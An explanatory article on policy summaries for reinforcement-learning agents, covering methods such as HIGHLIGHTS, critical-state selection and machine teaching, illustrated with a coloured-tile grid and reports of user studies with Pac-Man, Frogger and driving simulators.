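# Policy summaries and the mismatch between human and agent representations of a state

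## What is a policy summary, and who is teaching whom?

A policy summary is a small selection from a trained agent's behaviour, or a short description of that behaviour, that helps a person understand how the agent acts in general. An agent here is any program or machine that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a player in a video game, a robot that searches collapsed buildings, or software that recommends treatments. Many agents learn by reinforcement learning, which means they try actions and adjust to the rewards that follow. The result is often hard to understand, even for the people who built it. A summary is typically a handful of short video clips or a page of example situations with the agent's action in each. It is meant for someone who has to choose between agents, work beside one, or decide how much to leave to it.

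In a policy summary, the agent teaches and the person learns. The roles reverse when a person shows or tells an agent what to do. In both cases, the teacher and learner may attend to different things in the same situation, so a lesson that is clear to the teacher can mislead the learner.

### A grid of coloured tiles

In a simple example, an agent stands on one tile of a three-by-three board. The central tile is blue, the one to its right is red, and the other seven are white, as is the floor around the board. The agent can move one tile up, down, left or right, or stay put. If it tries to step off the board, it stays where it is. A *state* is the situation at one moment, here the board and the agent's position on it. An *action* is any of the agent's five options. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that scores its immediate outcome: 10 if the agent ends up on blue, which also ends the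 run, −10 if it ends up on red, and −1 if it ends up on white.

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. For this board a best policy fits into a small table:

| | Left column | Middle column | Right column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | white: step right | white: step down | white: step left |
| Middle row | white: step right | blue: the run ends | red: step left |
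| Bottom row | white: step right | white: step up | white: step left |

A *trajectory* is a run of consecutive states together with the agent's actions in them, for instance left and then down from the top right corner. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy. In the top right corner, stepping left has a Q-value of −1 + 10 = 9. Stepping down leads across the red tile and has a Q-value of −10 + 10 = 0. In the top left corner, stepping right and stepping down both come to 9, so it does not matter which of the two the agent takes. (Most real systems also discount rewards that arrive later, which the example leaves out.)

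A *representation* is the information about a state that an agent or a person uses to decide what to do, and each quantity in it is a *feature*. This agent registers the colour under it and the colours on its four sides, including the colour of the floor. It has no feature for position, whereas a person looking at the board sees both the colours and where everything is. The top left and bottom left corners are therefore different states to the person, but the agent represents both as white with white on all four sides, so its policy has to give the same action in both.

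Someone watching this agent might well conclude that it heads for the centre. That correctly predicts where every run on this board ends, but the prediction would fail if the blue tile moved to a corner. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) reports the same interpretation on a larger board, nine tiles by nine with five kinds of tile. Participants were told that the agent navigated by colour alone, but some still explained its moves by position. One wrote that it seemed to be "trying to get to the center of the screen".

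### Why show a selection?

The policy above needs no summary, because eight instructions describe it completely. But if the colours change from run to run, three colours on nine tiles make 19,683 different boards, and 177,147 states once the agent's position is included. Real agents face far more states. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) gives the example of a self-driving car, which decides what to do based on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of cameras, radar and laser scanners. These combine into too many states to list what the car does in each, and even an experienced driver has never met or thought about many of them.

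*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), which introduced a method for picking out an agent's important moments, gives two reasons to show people a summary rather than have them watch the agent at work. Much of what an agent encounters is dull, like an hour in a traffic jam, and people who watch long recordings stop paying attention or give up, perhaps just before the part that matters.

Choosing runs at random makes this worse. In the small grid, the agent visibly avoids red only when it starts in one of the two right-hand corners, out of eight possible starting tiles. A viewer who watches three runs from random starting tiles has a 42 per cent chance of never seeing this behaviour. A single run from the top right corner would have been enough to show it.

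Amir and Amir asked people to watch clips of two Pac-Man players and pick the better one. People did worse with random clips than with selected ones, and worse still with clips from the opening of the game. For the pair of players that differed most in skill, the opening clips were misleading. Amir and Amir suspect that the stronger player took more risks early on and so looked like the weaker one.

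### Global and local explanations

A *local* explanation accounts for a single decision, for example that the agent stepped left because there was red below it. A *global* explanation describes the policy as a whole. Amir and colleagues illustrate the difference with a medical agent. A local explanation would say why the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, whereas a global summary would show a range of patients and the treatment the agent would assign to each. People usually ask for a local explanation after the agent has acted and consult a summary beforehand, while they are deciding whether and where to use the agent.

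A summary need not give reasons for the agent's choices. The medical summary could consist entirely of cases and treatments, and a clinician who studied it might predict the agent's choices quite well without knowing the reasons for them. To convey those reasons as well, a designer can attach a local explanation to each case.

The most recent survey of the field, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), classes summaries as global explanations. It reviews more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a particular sequence of interactions, or a single action. Of the works that explain a policy, 88 express it in a readable form such as a decision tree, 49 make the description of the agent's environment readable, 10 offer tools for visual analysis, and 29 summarise the policy. Among the works that summarise, 13 show sequences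 of states and actions, 8 show individual critical states, 6 estimate how much each feature contributes to the agent's choices overall, and 2 compare one policy with another.

Summaries are thus a fairly small part of the field. They appeal because they show the viewer an agent's behaviour without requiring the viewer to understand the mechanism that produces it. But they leave out most of the policy, which the viewer has to infer.

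### Filling in what the examples leave out

Researchers have two standard models of how a learner, human or machine, gets from a few examples to a whole policy. In *imitation learning*, the learner predicts actions directly from those seen in similar states, with no notion of a reward or a goal. Suppose a viewer has seen one trajectory on the grid, left and then down from the top right corner. The viewer would correctly expect a step left from the bottom right corner, which has red next to it like the top right corner. But the viewer might wrongly expect a step down from the bottom middle tile, because it has blue next to it like the top middle tile.

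In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the learner infers the reward that would explain the behaviour, then works out the actions from that reward. The same trajectory suggests that blue is worth reaching and red worth avoiding, so the learner predicts that the agent will step up from the bottom middle tile. However, many reward functions are consistent with the same demonstrations, as *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) notes. On the grid, any penalty for red that exceeds the penalty for white would produce the same two steps. A reward for being in the centre would fit those steps as well as a reward for being on blue.

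Engineers devised both methods to help machines learn from people, but the methods also serve as hypotheses about how people learn from machines. In the study by Lage and colleagues, participants described reasoning that resembled each method. One compared colours and relied on what was most frequent for each. Another decided that "the computer seems to be always working towards a blue square".

### The two directions of teaching

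When the agent teaches, it demonstrates its own behaviour. Researchers have also tried giving people the numbers that the agent maximises, but according to *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people find these numbers overwhelming and unintuitive when the policy and its environment are complex. Demonstrations have proved a workable substitute. Some researchers now organise them much like a course, starting with easy examples and moving on to harder ones, testing the learner at intervals, and adding demonstrations where the answers are wrong.

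When the person teaches, the lesson is a demonstration or a piece of advice. People usually teach this way because nobody can write down a reward that covers everything that matters. A car should arrive soon and drive safely, among much else, and it is easier to drive well than to define good driving. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, point out that the driver may rely on high-level features of the scene, while the car has only the much lower-level features supplied by its distance sensors and cameras. Most methods assume that the learner has the features on which the reward depends. If it does not, it may perform badly and behave unexpectedly, even when it learns from good driving.

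The same problem arises in the grid. Suppose a person wants the agent to walk to the top left corner and wait there, and demonstrates this several times, once starting from the bottom left. The two corners are identical to the agent, so the demonstrations show it two different actions, leaving and waiting, for what it treats as one state. More demonstrations will not help unless the agent keeps a record of how it got where it is. Advice such as "wait at the top" will not help either, because it refers to a feature missing from the agent's representation.

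The mismatch between representations causes different problems depending on who is teaching. A viewer who thinks an agent's policy depends on position, when it depends on colour, will have false expectations and may rely on the agent where it will fail. An agent that lacks a feature its human teacher relies on will act wrongly. The available examples also differ, because researchers can run an agent in simulation as often as they like and choose from everything it does, but can learn a person's policy only from what that person happens to do or can say.

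### Where the problem came from

Policy summarisation became a research problem in its own right with *Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018), a short paper for the "Blue Sky Ideas" track of a conference on autonomous agents. The paper argued that "explainable AI" was too broad a goal to measure progress against, and proposed the more specific goal of developing methods that give people an overview of an agent's strategy before it acts. (It uses "strategy" where most later authors use "policy".) Their 2019 article develops the proposal at greater length. Both are position papers, and much of what they say about how summaries would help is conjecture, labelled as such.

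Amir and colleagues divide the task into three parts. The first is the *representation of world states*, a way of encoding states that a person can understand. A search-and-rescue robot may work from raw sensor readings as well as a map. For its operator, designers might reduce all this to the current map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area, and merge states that the operator has no reason to tell apart. To find such encodings, they suggest asking domain experts or studying programs in which many people have written down the strategy they would follow themselves, to see which distinctions those people made.

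*State extraction*, the second part, is the choice of what to show. In its simplest form, the task is to use a simulator of the agent to choose k state-action pairs, T = ⟨(s₁, a₁), …, (sₖ, aₖ)⟩, where k is the most a viewer can be expected to review. Another option is to look for the smallest set that still guarantees, say, a certain coverage of the possible states. The 2018 paper describes choosing pairs either by the agent's own estimates of where a decision matters or by what people consider important. The 2019 article adds a third method, choosing the examples from which a learner could best reconstruct the whole policy.

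The third part is the *interface*. Video suits a robot or a car, but text or charts may be better for an agent that gives investment advice. Under the proposal, viewers should also be able to steer the summary and ask about situations it omits, in their own language and without setting low-level parameters.

The representation of states arguably comes first, because nobody can show a state without some way of presenting it. Amir and colleagues expected trouble with it from the start, writing in 2018 that an agent's internal representation probably does not match its user's notion of what matters in a decision. An investment agent might weigh short-term and long-term trends and political events, while its user looks mainly at the price. Judging by Saulières's classification of the field, research on representation has been largely separate from research on summaries. He lists 16 works that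 group or transform an agent's states so that people can understand them, and files them under readable descriptions of the environment, separately from the 29 works on summaries.

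## How are the important moments of an agent's behaviour selected?

A simple way to choose what to show is to score every state and keep those with the highest scores. HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's method, computes the scores from the agent's Q-values. Other methods use a different score, avoid repetition in a different way, or choose from a wider set of states.

### Scoring a state

For Amir and Amir, a state is important if a wrong action there would cost the agent a lot. A driver in a city can often take this turn or the next and arrive at about the same time, but missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. They define the importance of a state s as

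I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a),

which is the Q-value of the best available action minus the Q-value of the worst. Researchers had already used this measure in systems where one agent advises another, to pick the moments when advice is worth giving.

On the small grid of coloured tiles, the top right corner has an importance of 9, which is the difference in value between stepping left and stepping onto red. The top left corner has an importance of only 1, since the worst the agent can do there is waste a move. The red tile scores 10, and the three white tiles next to blue score 2. A three-state summary would therefore show the right-hand column, where the red tile affects what the agent should do.

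### Building the summary

HIGHLIGHTS runs the agent in a simulator and goes through the same steps at every state. With the settings from the Pac-Man experiments, they are:

1. Record the state and the agent's action, and keep the latest 40 such pairs in memory.
2. Compute the importance of the state.
3. Add the state to the summary if there is a free place, or if it is more important than the least important state already there, which it then replaces.
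4. Ten states later, save the 40 pairs in memory as a clip. The clip shows the 29 states before the important one, the important state itself, and the ten after it.
5. Consider no new candidates until 50 states after an addition, so that clips do not overlap.

The algorithm ran 50 simulations to select the five clips in the summary. Amir and Amir used clips rather than single states because an action is often hard to understand without its context.

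The algorithm selects states while the agent plays, which saves time and memory, but a moderately important state can then block a much more important one. If a state enters the summary and the agent runs into serious danger 20 states later, the clip has already ended, but the danger still falls inside the gap required between selected states. It will be missing from the summary unless something similar happens again outside the gap. A version that worked through complete recordings could avoid this by picking the most important states first.

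### Avoiding repetition

The highest-scoring states are often alike. A viewer learns little more from five narrow escapes from a ghost than from one, and the five leave no room in the summary for anything else. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar state in the summary, and replaces that state if the new one is more important.

Suppose that the summary has room for two clips and that we can ignore the gap between them. Four states arrive in the order A, B, C, D. C resembles B, and D resembles A.

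| New state | Importance | HIGHLIGHTS then holds | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV then holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | A | A |
| B | 150 | A, B | A, B |
| C | 143 | B, C | A, B |
| D | 30 | B, C | B, D |

HIGHLIGHTS replaces A with C because C's importance is 143 and A's is 1. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares C with B and rejects it, although C is the second most important of the four states. It then compares D with A and replaces A with D. The viewer sees a less dramatic moment but a wider range of behaviour.

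Which states are selected depends on how the algorithm measures similarity between them. Amir and Amir suggest using the straight-line distance between two states' features when states are represented by features. If those are the agent's features, the distance between the two left-hand corners of the grid is zero, although a person sees two different places. The summary can then leave out a state that would have looked new to the viewer, or include two clips that look the same.

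### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir trained three Pac-Man players for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, and they averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. In the first experiment, 40 people judged every pair of players with each kind of clip (selected, random and opening). The videos did not show the score. Participants chose the player they would want to play on their behalf and earned ten cents for each correct choice.

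The odds of a correct choice (the number of right answers for each wrong one) were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with opening clips, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. Someone who would be right half the time with random clips would be right about 70 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS. The advantage over random clips was statistically significant only for the players with 400 and 2,000 games of training. Participants found it hard to tell the two weakest players apart with any summary, and easy to tell the weakest from the strongest even with random clips.

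A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. Compared with random clips, HIGHLIGHTS made the odds of a correct choice 3.1 times as high, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV made them 5.2 times as high. The two versions differed significantly only for the hardest pair, where the odds were 4.2 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV as with HIGHLIGHTS. Some of this difference may be chance, since people did worse on this pair with HIGHLIGHTS than in the first experiment, but it remained significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data.

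Participants' explanations suggest why diversity helped. Many cited a clip in the diverse summary of the weakest player that showed a ghost catching Pac-Man. The clip happened to point to the right answer, but a single vivid event could also mislead viewers. HIGHLIGHTS ignores how often such moments occur when it selects clips, so viewers cannot tell a common mistake from a rare one. Amir and Amir recommend that summaries also convey how likely each situation is.

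People's confidence was a poor indicator of their accuracy. In the first experiment, people judged the middle pair more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS summaries than with random clips, but they were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers may find any short summary sufficient because they do not know what it leaves out.

### Critical states

*Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) calls a state critical if a few actions are good and most of the others are much worse. It gives two definitions, either of which can be used to identify such states.

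One method uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions. A state is critical if its entropy falls below a chosen threshold, meaning the agent nearly always takes one of a few actions there. This works only if the agent acts roughly at random when the choice does not matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning often produces agents that always take the same action in a given state, even when another would do equally well, so every state counts as critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used a training method that rewards the agent for acting as randomly as it can while still doing its task.

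The other definition uses Q-values. A state is critical if the best action's Q-value exceeds the average over all actions by more than a threshold. Huang and colleagues found this more reliable in practice, because an agent can learn to raise its entropy by exploiting quirks of its environment. The grid shows how the measure differs from the one in HIGHLIGHTS:

| Tile | Best Q-value | Worst | Average | Best minus worst | Best minus average |
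|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand corners | 9 | 8 | 8.4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| White tiles next to blue | 10 | 8 | 8.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Right-hand corners | 9 | 0 | 6.6 | 9 | 2.4 |
| Red tile | 10 | 0 | 5.2 | 10 | 4.8 |

Both measures rank the tiles in the same order. In a right-hand corner, only one of the five actions is a serious mistake, but on the red tile two are, because staying put and bumping into the edge both leave the agent on red. The measure that subtracts the average reflects this difference, so the red tile scores twice as high as the corners.

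To avoid repetition, Huang and colleagues recorded 10,000 steps of an agent's behaviour, sorted the most critical tenth of the states into ten groups by similarity, and showed the most critical state from each group. They measured similarity by the output of the last hidden layer of the agent's neural network, so here too the agent's representation determines which states count as similar.

The summary is meant for someone who knows the task and has a sense of which states are critical. Such a viewer can check whether the agent does the wrong thing in a critical state, treats a harmless state as critical, or fails to treat a dangerous one as critical. To find out which of these errors people notice, Huang and colleagues made sets of critical states for the video game Pong, each with at most one error, and tested them on 72 people. Participants who saw a wrong action trusted the agent much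 less. Extra or missing critical states made no significant difference to participants' ratings. A missing state is especially hard to spot because the viewer has to infer from a few examples what else the agent would treat as critical.

In the main experiment, 60 people judged two policies for steering a car on a simulated motorway. The policies crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the second failed in some simple situations that the first could handle. For each policy, participants saw ten critical states, ten random states, or a one-minute recording. Only those who saw critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the stronger one. They also gave the weaker policy lower trust ratings, but this difference was not statistically significant.

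### Other reasons to show a moment

A moment can be worth showing even if little depends on the agent's choice. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, log what an agent does during training and testing and search the log for several kinds of moment:

- *Frequent and rare situations*, according to how often the agent visited each state. Frequent ones show typical behaviour, while rare ones may reveal gaps in the agent's experience or dangers that it has learned to avoid.
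- *Certain and uncertain decisions*, according to how evenly the agent spread its choices over the actions. The measure is −Σ p ln p / ln N, where p is the share of each action and N the number of actions. It is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it did everything equally often.
- *Favourable and adverse situations*. The value of a state is the Q-value of its best action. A situation is favourable if no state that can follow it has a higher value, and adverse if none has a lower value.
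- *Sequences* that follow the agent's most likely path from an adverse situation to a favourable one.

They tested summaries of each kind on Frogger, a game in which the player steers frogs across a busy road and a river to reach lily pads. They built three agents. One played well. Another could see cars from far away, which made it so cautious that it lost most of its lives by running out of time. The third received a penalty of 10,000 for dying in the river, instead of the usual 200, and never got past the bank.

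Of 82 people recruited, Sequeira and Gervasio analysed the answers of 77. Each person watched all three agents in six of eleven types of summary, believing that they were human players. One question was which parts of the game each player needed to practise. The table compares the answers with where the agents actually died, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 1:

| Clips shown | Good player | Cautious player | Player that avoids water |
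|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable situations | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| Adverse situations | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| Favourable and adverse | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.66 |
| Frequent situations | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Rare situations | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Frequent and rare | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| One sequence | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.62 |

Favourable moments gave an accurate picture of the good player and a misleading one of the cautious player, and adverse moments did the reverse. People who need a summary do not know beforehand which sort of agent it describes, so they cannot rely on either selection. Mixing frequent and rare situations worked best overall. However, only about 42 people viewed each type of summary, so individual figures in the table might differ if the study were repeated.

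The poor results for the agent that avoids water may be partly due to how answers were scored. The agent never entered the river, so it never died there. If a viewer sensibly answered that it needed practice on the river, that answer would have counted as wrong.

### Limits of the importance score

Amir and Amir pointed out that their score depends on which actions are available. Suppose the agent on the grid gains a sixth option, to give up, which ends the run with a reward of −100. No sensible agent would choose it, but it is now the worst action everywhere. All four corners now have an importance of 109, and the four tiles next to blue, including the red one, have an importance of 110. The score no longer distinguishes a corner beside red from a corner far from it. The more actions an agent has, the more likely one of them is to be irrelevant and terrible. Subtracting the average Q-value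 instead of the lowest makes the score less sensitive to such an action, and on this grid it keeps the original order. Amir and Amir suggest using the variance of the Q-values, among other alternatives.

A deeper problem is that the Q-values are the agent's own estimates. If the agent on the grid has not yet learned that red lowers its reward, its Q-values for the top right corner will be close together, and the corner will get a low score. The summary will then omit the place where the agent is most likely to make a mistake. The Pac-Man results are consistent with this. People clearly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to random clips only for the best-trained player. One possible reason, according to Amir and Amir, is that the other two players had less accurate Q-values. Another is that the weaker players had fewer skills to show. Amir and Amir propose combining the scores of several agents.

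Huang and colleagues, in contrast, hold that the viewer needs to see the agent's own estimates, since a harmless state among those the agent rates as critical reveals that it has misunderstood something. Whether the agent should supply the score therefore depends on the viewer. An expert can use it to find errors, but a novice may mistake the summary for a reliable guide to the task's dangers.

The score also covers only the states the agent visits during the simulations. If every run on the grid started in the top left corner, a competent agent would never come near red, so no scoring method could show how it would behave there. This limitation matters most when conditions change after training.

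### States the agent would not normally reach

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, address this last problem by moving the agent to new states. They let the agent act as usual, then at a random moment hand control to a second policy that only explores. After a fixed number of steps the agent takes over again, and the viewer watches what it does. Because the second policy reaches each state through ordinary actions, that state is certain to be possible, at least in the training environment. Placing the agent directly in a random state would be simpler, but many such states could never occur.

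In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to find its way to a goal from one room of a four-room maze. It did well from that room but usually failed from another. Participants watched ten clips of the agent, then saw it in the unfamiliar room and had to pick its real continuation from three options. Guessing would have been right 33 per cent of the time. Participants who had watched random clips were right 4 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for clips of critical states and 36 per cent for clips chosen by the new method.

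The conventional clips misled participants in this task. They all came from the room where the agent did well, and one of the false continuations showed it succeeding. The new method seems to have removed this false impression without giving participants much understanding of the agent. The figures are rough because each group had only ten people. In another task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed or fail from a given position. The three groups were right 63, 64 and 69 per cent of the time, and the differences were not significant.

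The simple maze also favoured the method, because Frost and colleagues could write an ideal exploring policy by hand, whereas in most environments it would have to be learned. They do not expect the method to help if the agent later meets states it could not have reached in training, or if its actions start to have different effects everywhere.

### Later work

These experiments, from 2018 to 2021, used small agents in simple games or simulators. All participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. According to Saulières, much of the later research added information to the clips. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) combined HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with overlays that mark the parts of the image responsible for the agent's choice, and Septon and colleagues (2023) combined it with a breakdown of the reward into separate goals. Amitai, Septon and colleagues (2024)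 showed each clip next to a simulation of what would have happened after a different action, and selected the pairs with the greatest contrast.

Altmann and colleagues (2024) changed where the clips come from, using an evolutionary algorithm to vary the starting state and obtain more diverse trajectories. Other methods select clips based on where two agents disagree, or on what a model of the viewer would learn from them.

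*TREX* (2026), on agents with several objectives, still cites HIGHLIGHTS as an example of explanation by trajectories, alongside a method that finds the trajectories in the training data that most influenced the agent. In *BXRL*, by Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), the user defines a behaviour as a function that gives every policy a number, such as how often a car brakes late, and can then ask why the agent's number is high. The user can investigate a pattern that no single clip would reveal, but has to know what to ask about, whereas a summary can show behaviour that nobody thought to look for.

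## How can a summary be fitted to the way its viewer reasons?

HIGHLIGHTS and related methods score a state by its importance for the agent, without considering what a viewer would conclude from it. A designer can instead assume a model of how people infer a whole policy from examples, then search for the examples that would bring such a person's inferred policy closest to the agent's real one.

Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, took this approach with a simulated self-driving car. Passengers would like to know in advance whether the car tends to speed up and merge in front of other cars or brake and merge behind them. A clip of the car on an empty road does not help, because aggressive and cautious cars drive the same way there. A clip of the car cutting in just ahead of another shows how it trades safety against speed.

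### Summarising as teaching

Machine learning starts from examples and looks for a model that fits them. *Machine teaching* runs the other way: it starts from the model that a learner should end up with, and looks for the examples that will produce it. Lage and colleagues write policy summarisation as a problem of this kind:

maximise ρ(π̂(T, M), π*) over all summaries T with |T| = k.

Here π* is the agent's policy, T is a summary that consists of k state-action pairs from that policy, and M is a model of the viewer. The *reconstruction* π̂(T, M) is the policy that a viewer described by M would infer from T. The function ρ measures how similar π̂(T, M) is to π*, for instance by the share of states in which they give the same action.

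There are about 10²³ ways to choose ten states from a thousand, too many to try them all. In practice, algorithms build the summary greedily, adding the example that helps most at each step. Which example helps most depends on M. The two main candidates for M are a viewer who infers the agent's reward and a viewer who imitates the agent.

### A viewer who infers the reward

Suppose the agent's reward is a weighted sum of features, and the viewer knows the features but not the weights. For the car, the features are its closeness to the other car, acceleration, deviation from its initial speed, amount of turning, and distance from its goal. Each clip rules out the weights under which the car would have driven differently.

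Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, use the simpler example of a delivery robot that pays a cost for every step and an extra cost for crossing mud. Let m be the cost of mud, measured in steps. A viewer who sees the following demonstrations in turn can narrow m down:

| The robot's choice | What it implies | Range left for m |
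|---|---|---|
| Takes 2 extra steps to avoid mud | m is at least 2 | 2 or more |
| Crosses mud, which saves 4 steps | m is at most 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Takes 1 extra step to avoid mud | m is at least 1 | 2 to 4 |

The last demonstration adds nothing, since the viewer already knows that the penalty for mud is at least two steps. It would have been informative if it had come first, so the value of an example depends on what the viewer has already seen.

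The same reasoning works with any number of features. If the agent takes action a in state s, its weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0 for every other action b,

where μ(s, a) lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to accumulate if it takes a and then follows its policy. For the robot, the features are mud crossings and steps, and the weights are (−m, −1). The detour involves no mud and two more steps than the direct route, which crosses mud once. The difference between them is (−1, 2), and the inequality becomes m − 2 ≥ 0.

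Demonstrations can never reveal m exactly. If avoiding mud always takes 1, 2, 4 or 6 extra steps on the robot's maps, a robot with m = 2.5 will behave just like one with m = 3.5. In *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Niekum (2018) therefore consider a lesson complete once it has ruled out every reward outside the policy's *behavioural equivalence class*, the set of all rewards under which that policy is the best one.

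Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching or SCOT, looks for the fewest demonstrations that achieve this:

1. Compute the agent's policy and the expected feature totals μ for every state and action.
2. Write down the inequality for every state and every alternative action.
3. Remove the inequalities that follow from the others.
4. Run the agent from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each run demonstrates.
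5. Pick the run that demonstrates the most, then the run that adds the most to it, and so on until none are missing.

On the robot's maps, step 2 gives m ≥ 1, m ≥ 2, m ≤ 4 and m ≤ 6. Step 3 leaves m ≥ 2 and m ≤ 4. Two demonstrations cover these, or one if the robot meets both situations on the same delivery. Because step 5 is greedy, SCOT may use more demonstrations than necessary, though Brown and Niekum prove a limit on how far it can fall short.

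They compared SCOT with an earlier method by Cakmak and Lopes, which picks demonstrations that shrink the volume of the remaining weights. The test used 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, and the learner was a program that infers rewards. SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and the learner then took a wrong action in 0.7 per cent of states. The earlier method stopped after at most 8 pairs, which left 19 per cent of actions wrong, and it took nearly three hours, compared with one second for SCOT. One reason it stops early is that an agent sometimes shows two equally good actions in the same state. The remaining weights then lie on a flat surface, which has no volume even if it still contains very different rewards.

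No people took part in these tests. SCOT assumes that the learner remembers every inequality and applies it exactly, which is reasonable for a program but may not be for a person.

### How exact are people?

Huang and colleagues doubted that people reason this way. A passenger cannot tell an optimal manoeuvre from a very slightly worse one, so a clip that rules out a set of weights in theory may not rule it out for the passenger. When the researchers modelled an exact viewer, their algorithm selected a single clip from 21,216 possible traffic situations. That clip was enough for an exact viewer because every other candidate set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path in that situation.

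Huang and colleagues therefore designed viewers who tolerate some difference between the car's path and the path that would be best under some candidate weights. They tried three measures of this difference: the reward lost, the physical distance between the paths, and whether the car followed the same broad strategy, such as merging in front or behind. They also tried two responses to it. The viewer could discard the weights once the difference passed a threshold, or consider them less likely as it grew.

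To find out which model produced the most useful clips, the researchers recruited 191 people on Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of the 161 who passed an attention check. Participants watched the clips chosen for one of the models, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new situations and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A correct answer earned as many points as the confidence rating, and a wrong answer lost that many.

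The best clips came from the model that measures physical distance and discards weights beyond a threshold. People scored significantly higher with them than with the single clip for an exact viewer. Most of the other models did little better than the exact one. Huang and colleagues singled out the best model after seeing the results, so its lead may be partly luck. People who saw its clips also did not score significantly higher than another 28 people who saw eight clips from random situations.

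Participants who had seen the car merge in front but never behind tended to think it would always merge in front. In situations where the car would merge behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. Huang and colleagues then added clips until every strategy appeared at least once. With this addition, the clips chosen for the best model did beat random ones, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049), and any standard correction for multiple comparisons would push the p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. Random clips that covered every strategy did not significantly beat ordinary random clips.

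A viewer who reasoned about rewards would not make this mistake. After seeing the car merge in front once, the viewer could estimate how much its reward favors speed and work out when braking would be better. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may sometimes learn directly what the car does in each type of situation, without inferring its reward, or guess its strategy first and the details afterwards.

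Another possible explanation is that people draw conclusions from which clips were chosen. Brown and Niekum built a learner that assumes its teacher has picked the most informative demonstrations, so it also learns from what the teacher did not show. In simulations of a ball-sorting task, it learned faster from well-chosen demonstrations than a learner without this assumption. A person who reasoned similarly about the car might conclude that it never merges behind, because no clip shows it doing so. Such a viewer needs to see the exceptions even when they follow logically from the other clips.

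### A viewer who imitates

Lage and colleagues modelled the imitating viewer with a *similarity graph*, in which every state is a point and states with more similar features have stronger links. The summary fixes the actions at a few points. The action at every other point is the average of the actions at the points linked to it, weighted by link strength.

Imagine an agent that decides whether to treat patients, and four patients A, B, C and D. The summary shows that the agent treats A and does not treat D. B resembles A with strength 3 and C with strength 1, while C resembles D with strength 3. If we write 1 for treatment and 0 for none, B and C must satisfy

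B = (3 × 1 + C) / 4 and C = (B + 3 × 0) / 4,

which gives B = 0.8 and C = 0.2. The viewer predicts treatment for any patient above 0.5, so for B but not for C. B and C influence each other although the summary shows neither of them. When the agent has more than two actions, the model does the calculation for each action against all the others.

To build a summary for this viewer, the algorithm tries adding each remaining state with the agent's true action, recalculates the graph, and counts the wrong predictions left. It keeps the state that leaves the fewest and repeats the process until the summary is full. If the agent in fact treats C, the algorithm might add C. Adding B would be a waste because the viewer already predicts it correctly.

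The two kinds of viewer need different material. For the imitating viewer, Lage and colleagues selected separate states spread over the range of situations. For the reward-inferring viewer, they used SCOT to select short trajectories, limiting the total number of states.

### What happens if the model of the viewer is wrong?

Lage and colleagues first tested both kinds of summary on both kinds of simulated viewer, in three domains:

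- a grid of nine tiles by nine with five colours, each worth a different reward from −100 to 100;
- a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost and a single piece of food, walled in on three sides;
- a simulator of HIV treatment, where the agent sees six measurements of a patient's condition and decides whether to give each of two drugs.

They measured how often the viewer correctly predicted the agent's action in states outside the summary, and how well the reconstructed policy would perform if carried out.

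In nearly every case, viewers did best with summaries made for their way of reasoning. Imitation gave more accurate predictions for Pac-Man and HIV, and reward inference did so for the grid. In the grid, the imitating viewer knew only the colours of a tile and its neighbours, so it could not take account of a valuable tile three steps away, while the reward-inferring viewer could plan a route to it.

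The advantage of matching had two exceptions. In Pac-Man, the reward-inferring viewer did about as well with a summary made for imitation as with a matched one. In the HIV simulator, the imitating viewer made many wrong individual predictions from one mismatched summary, but the resulting policy still performed well.

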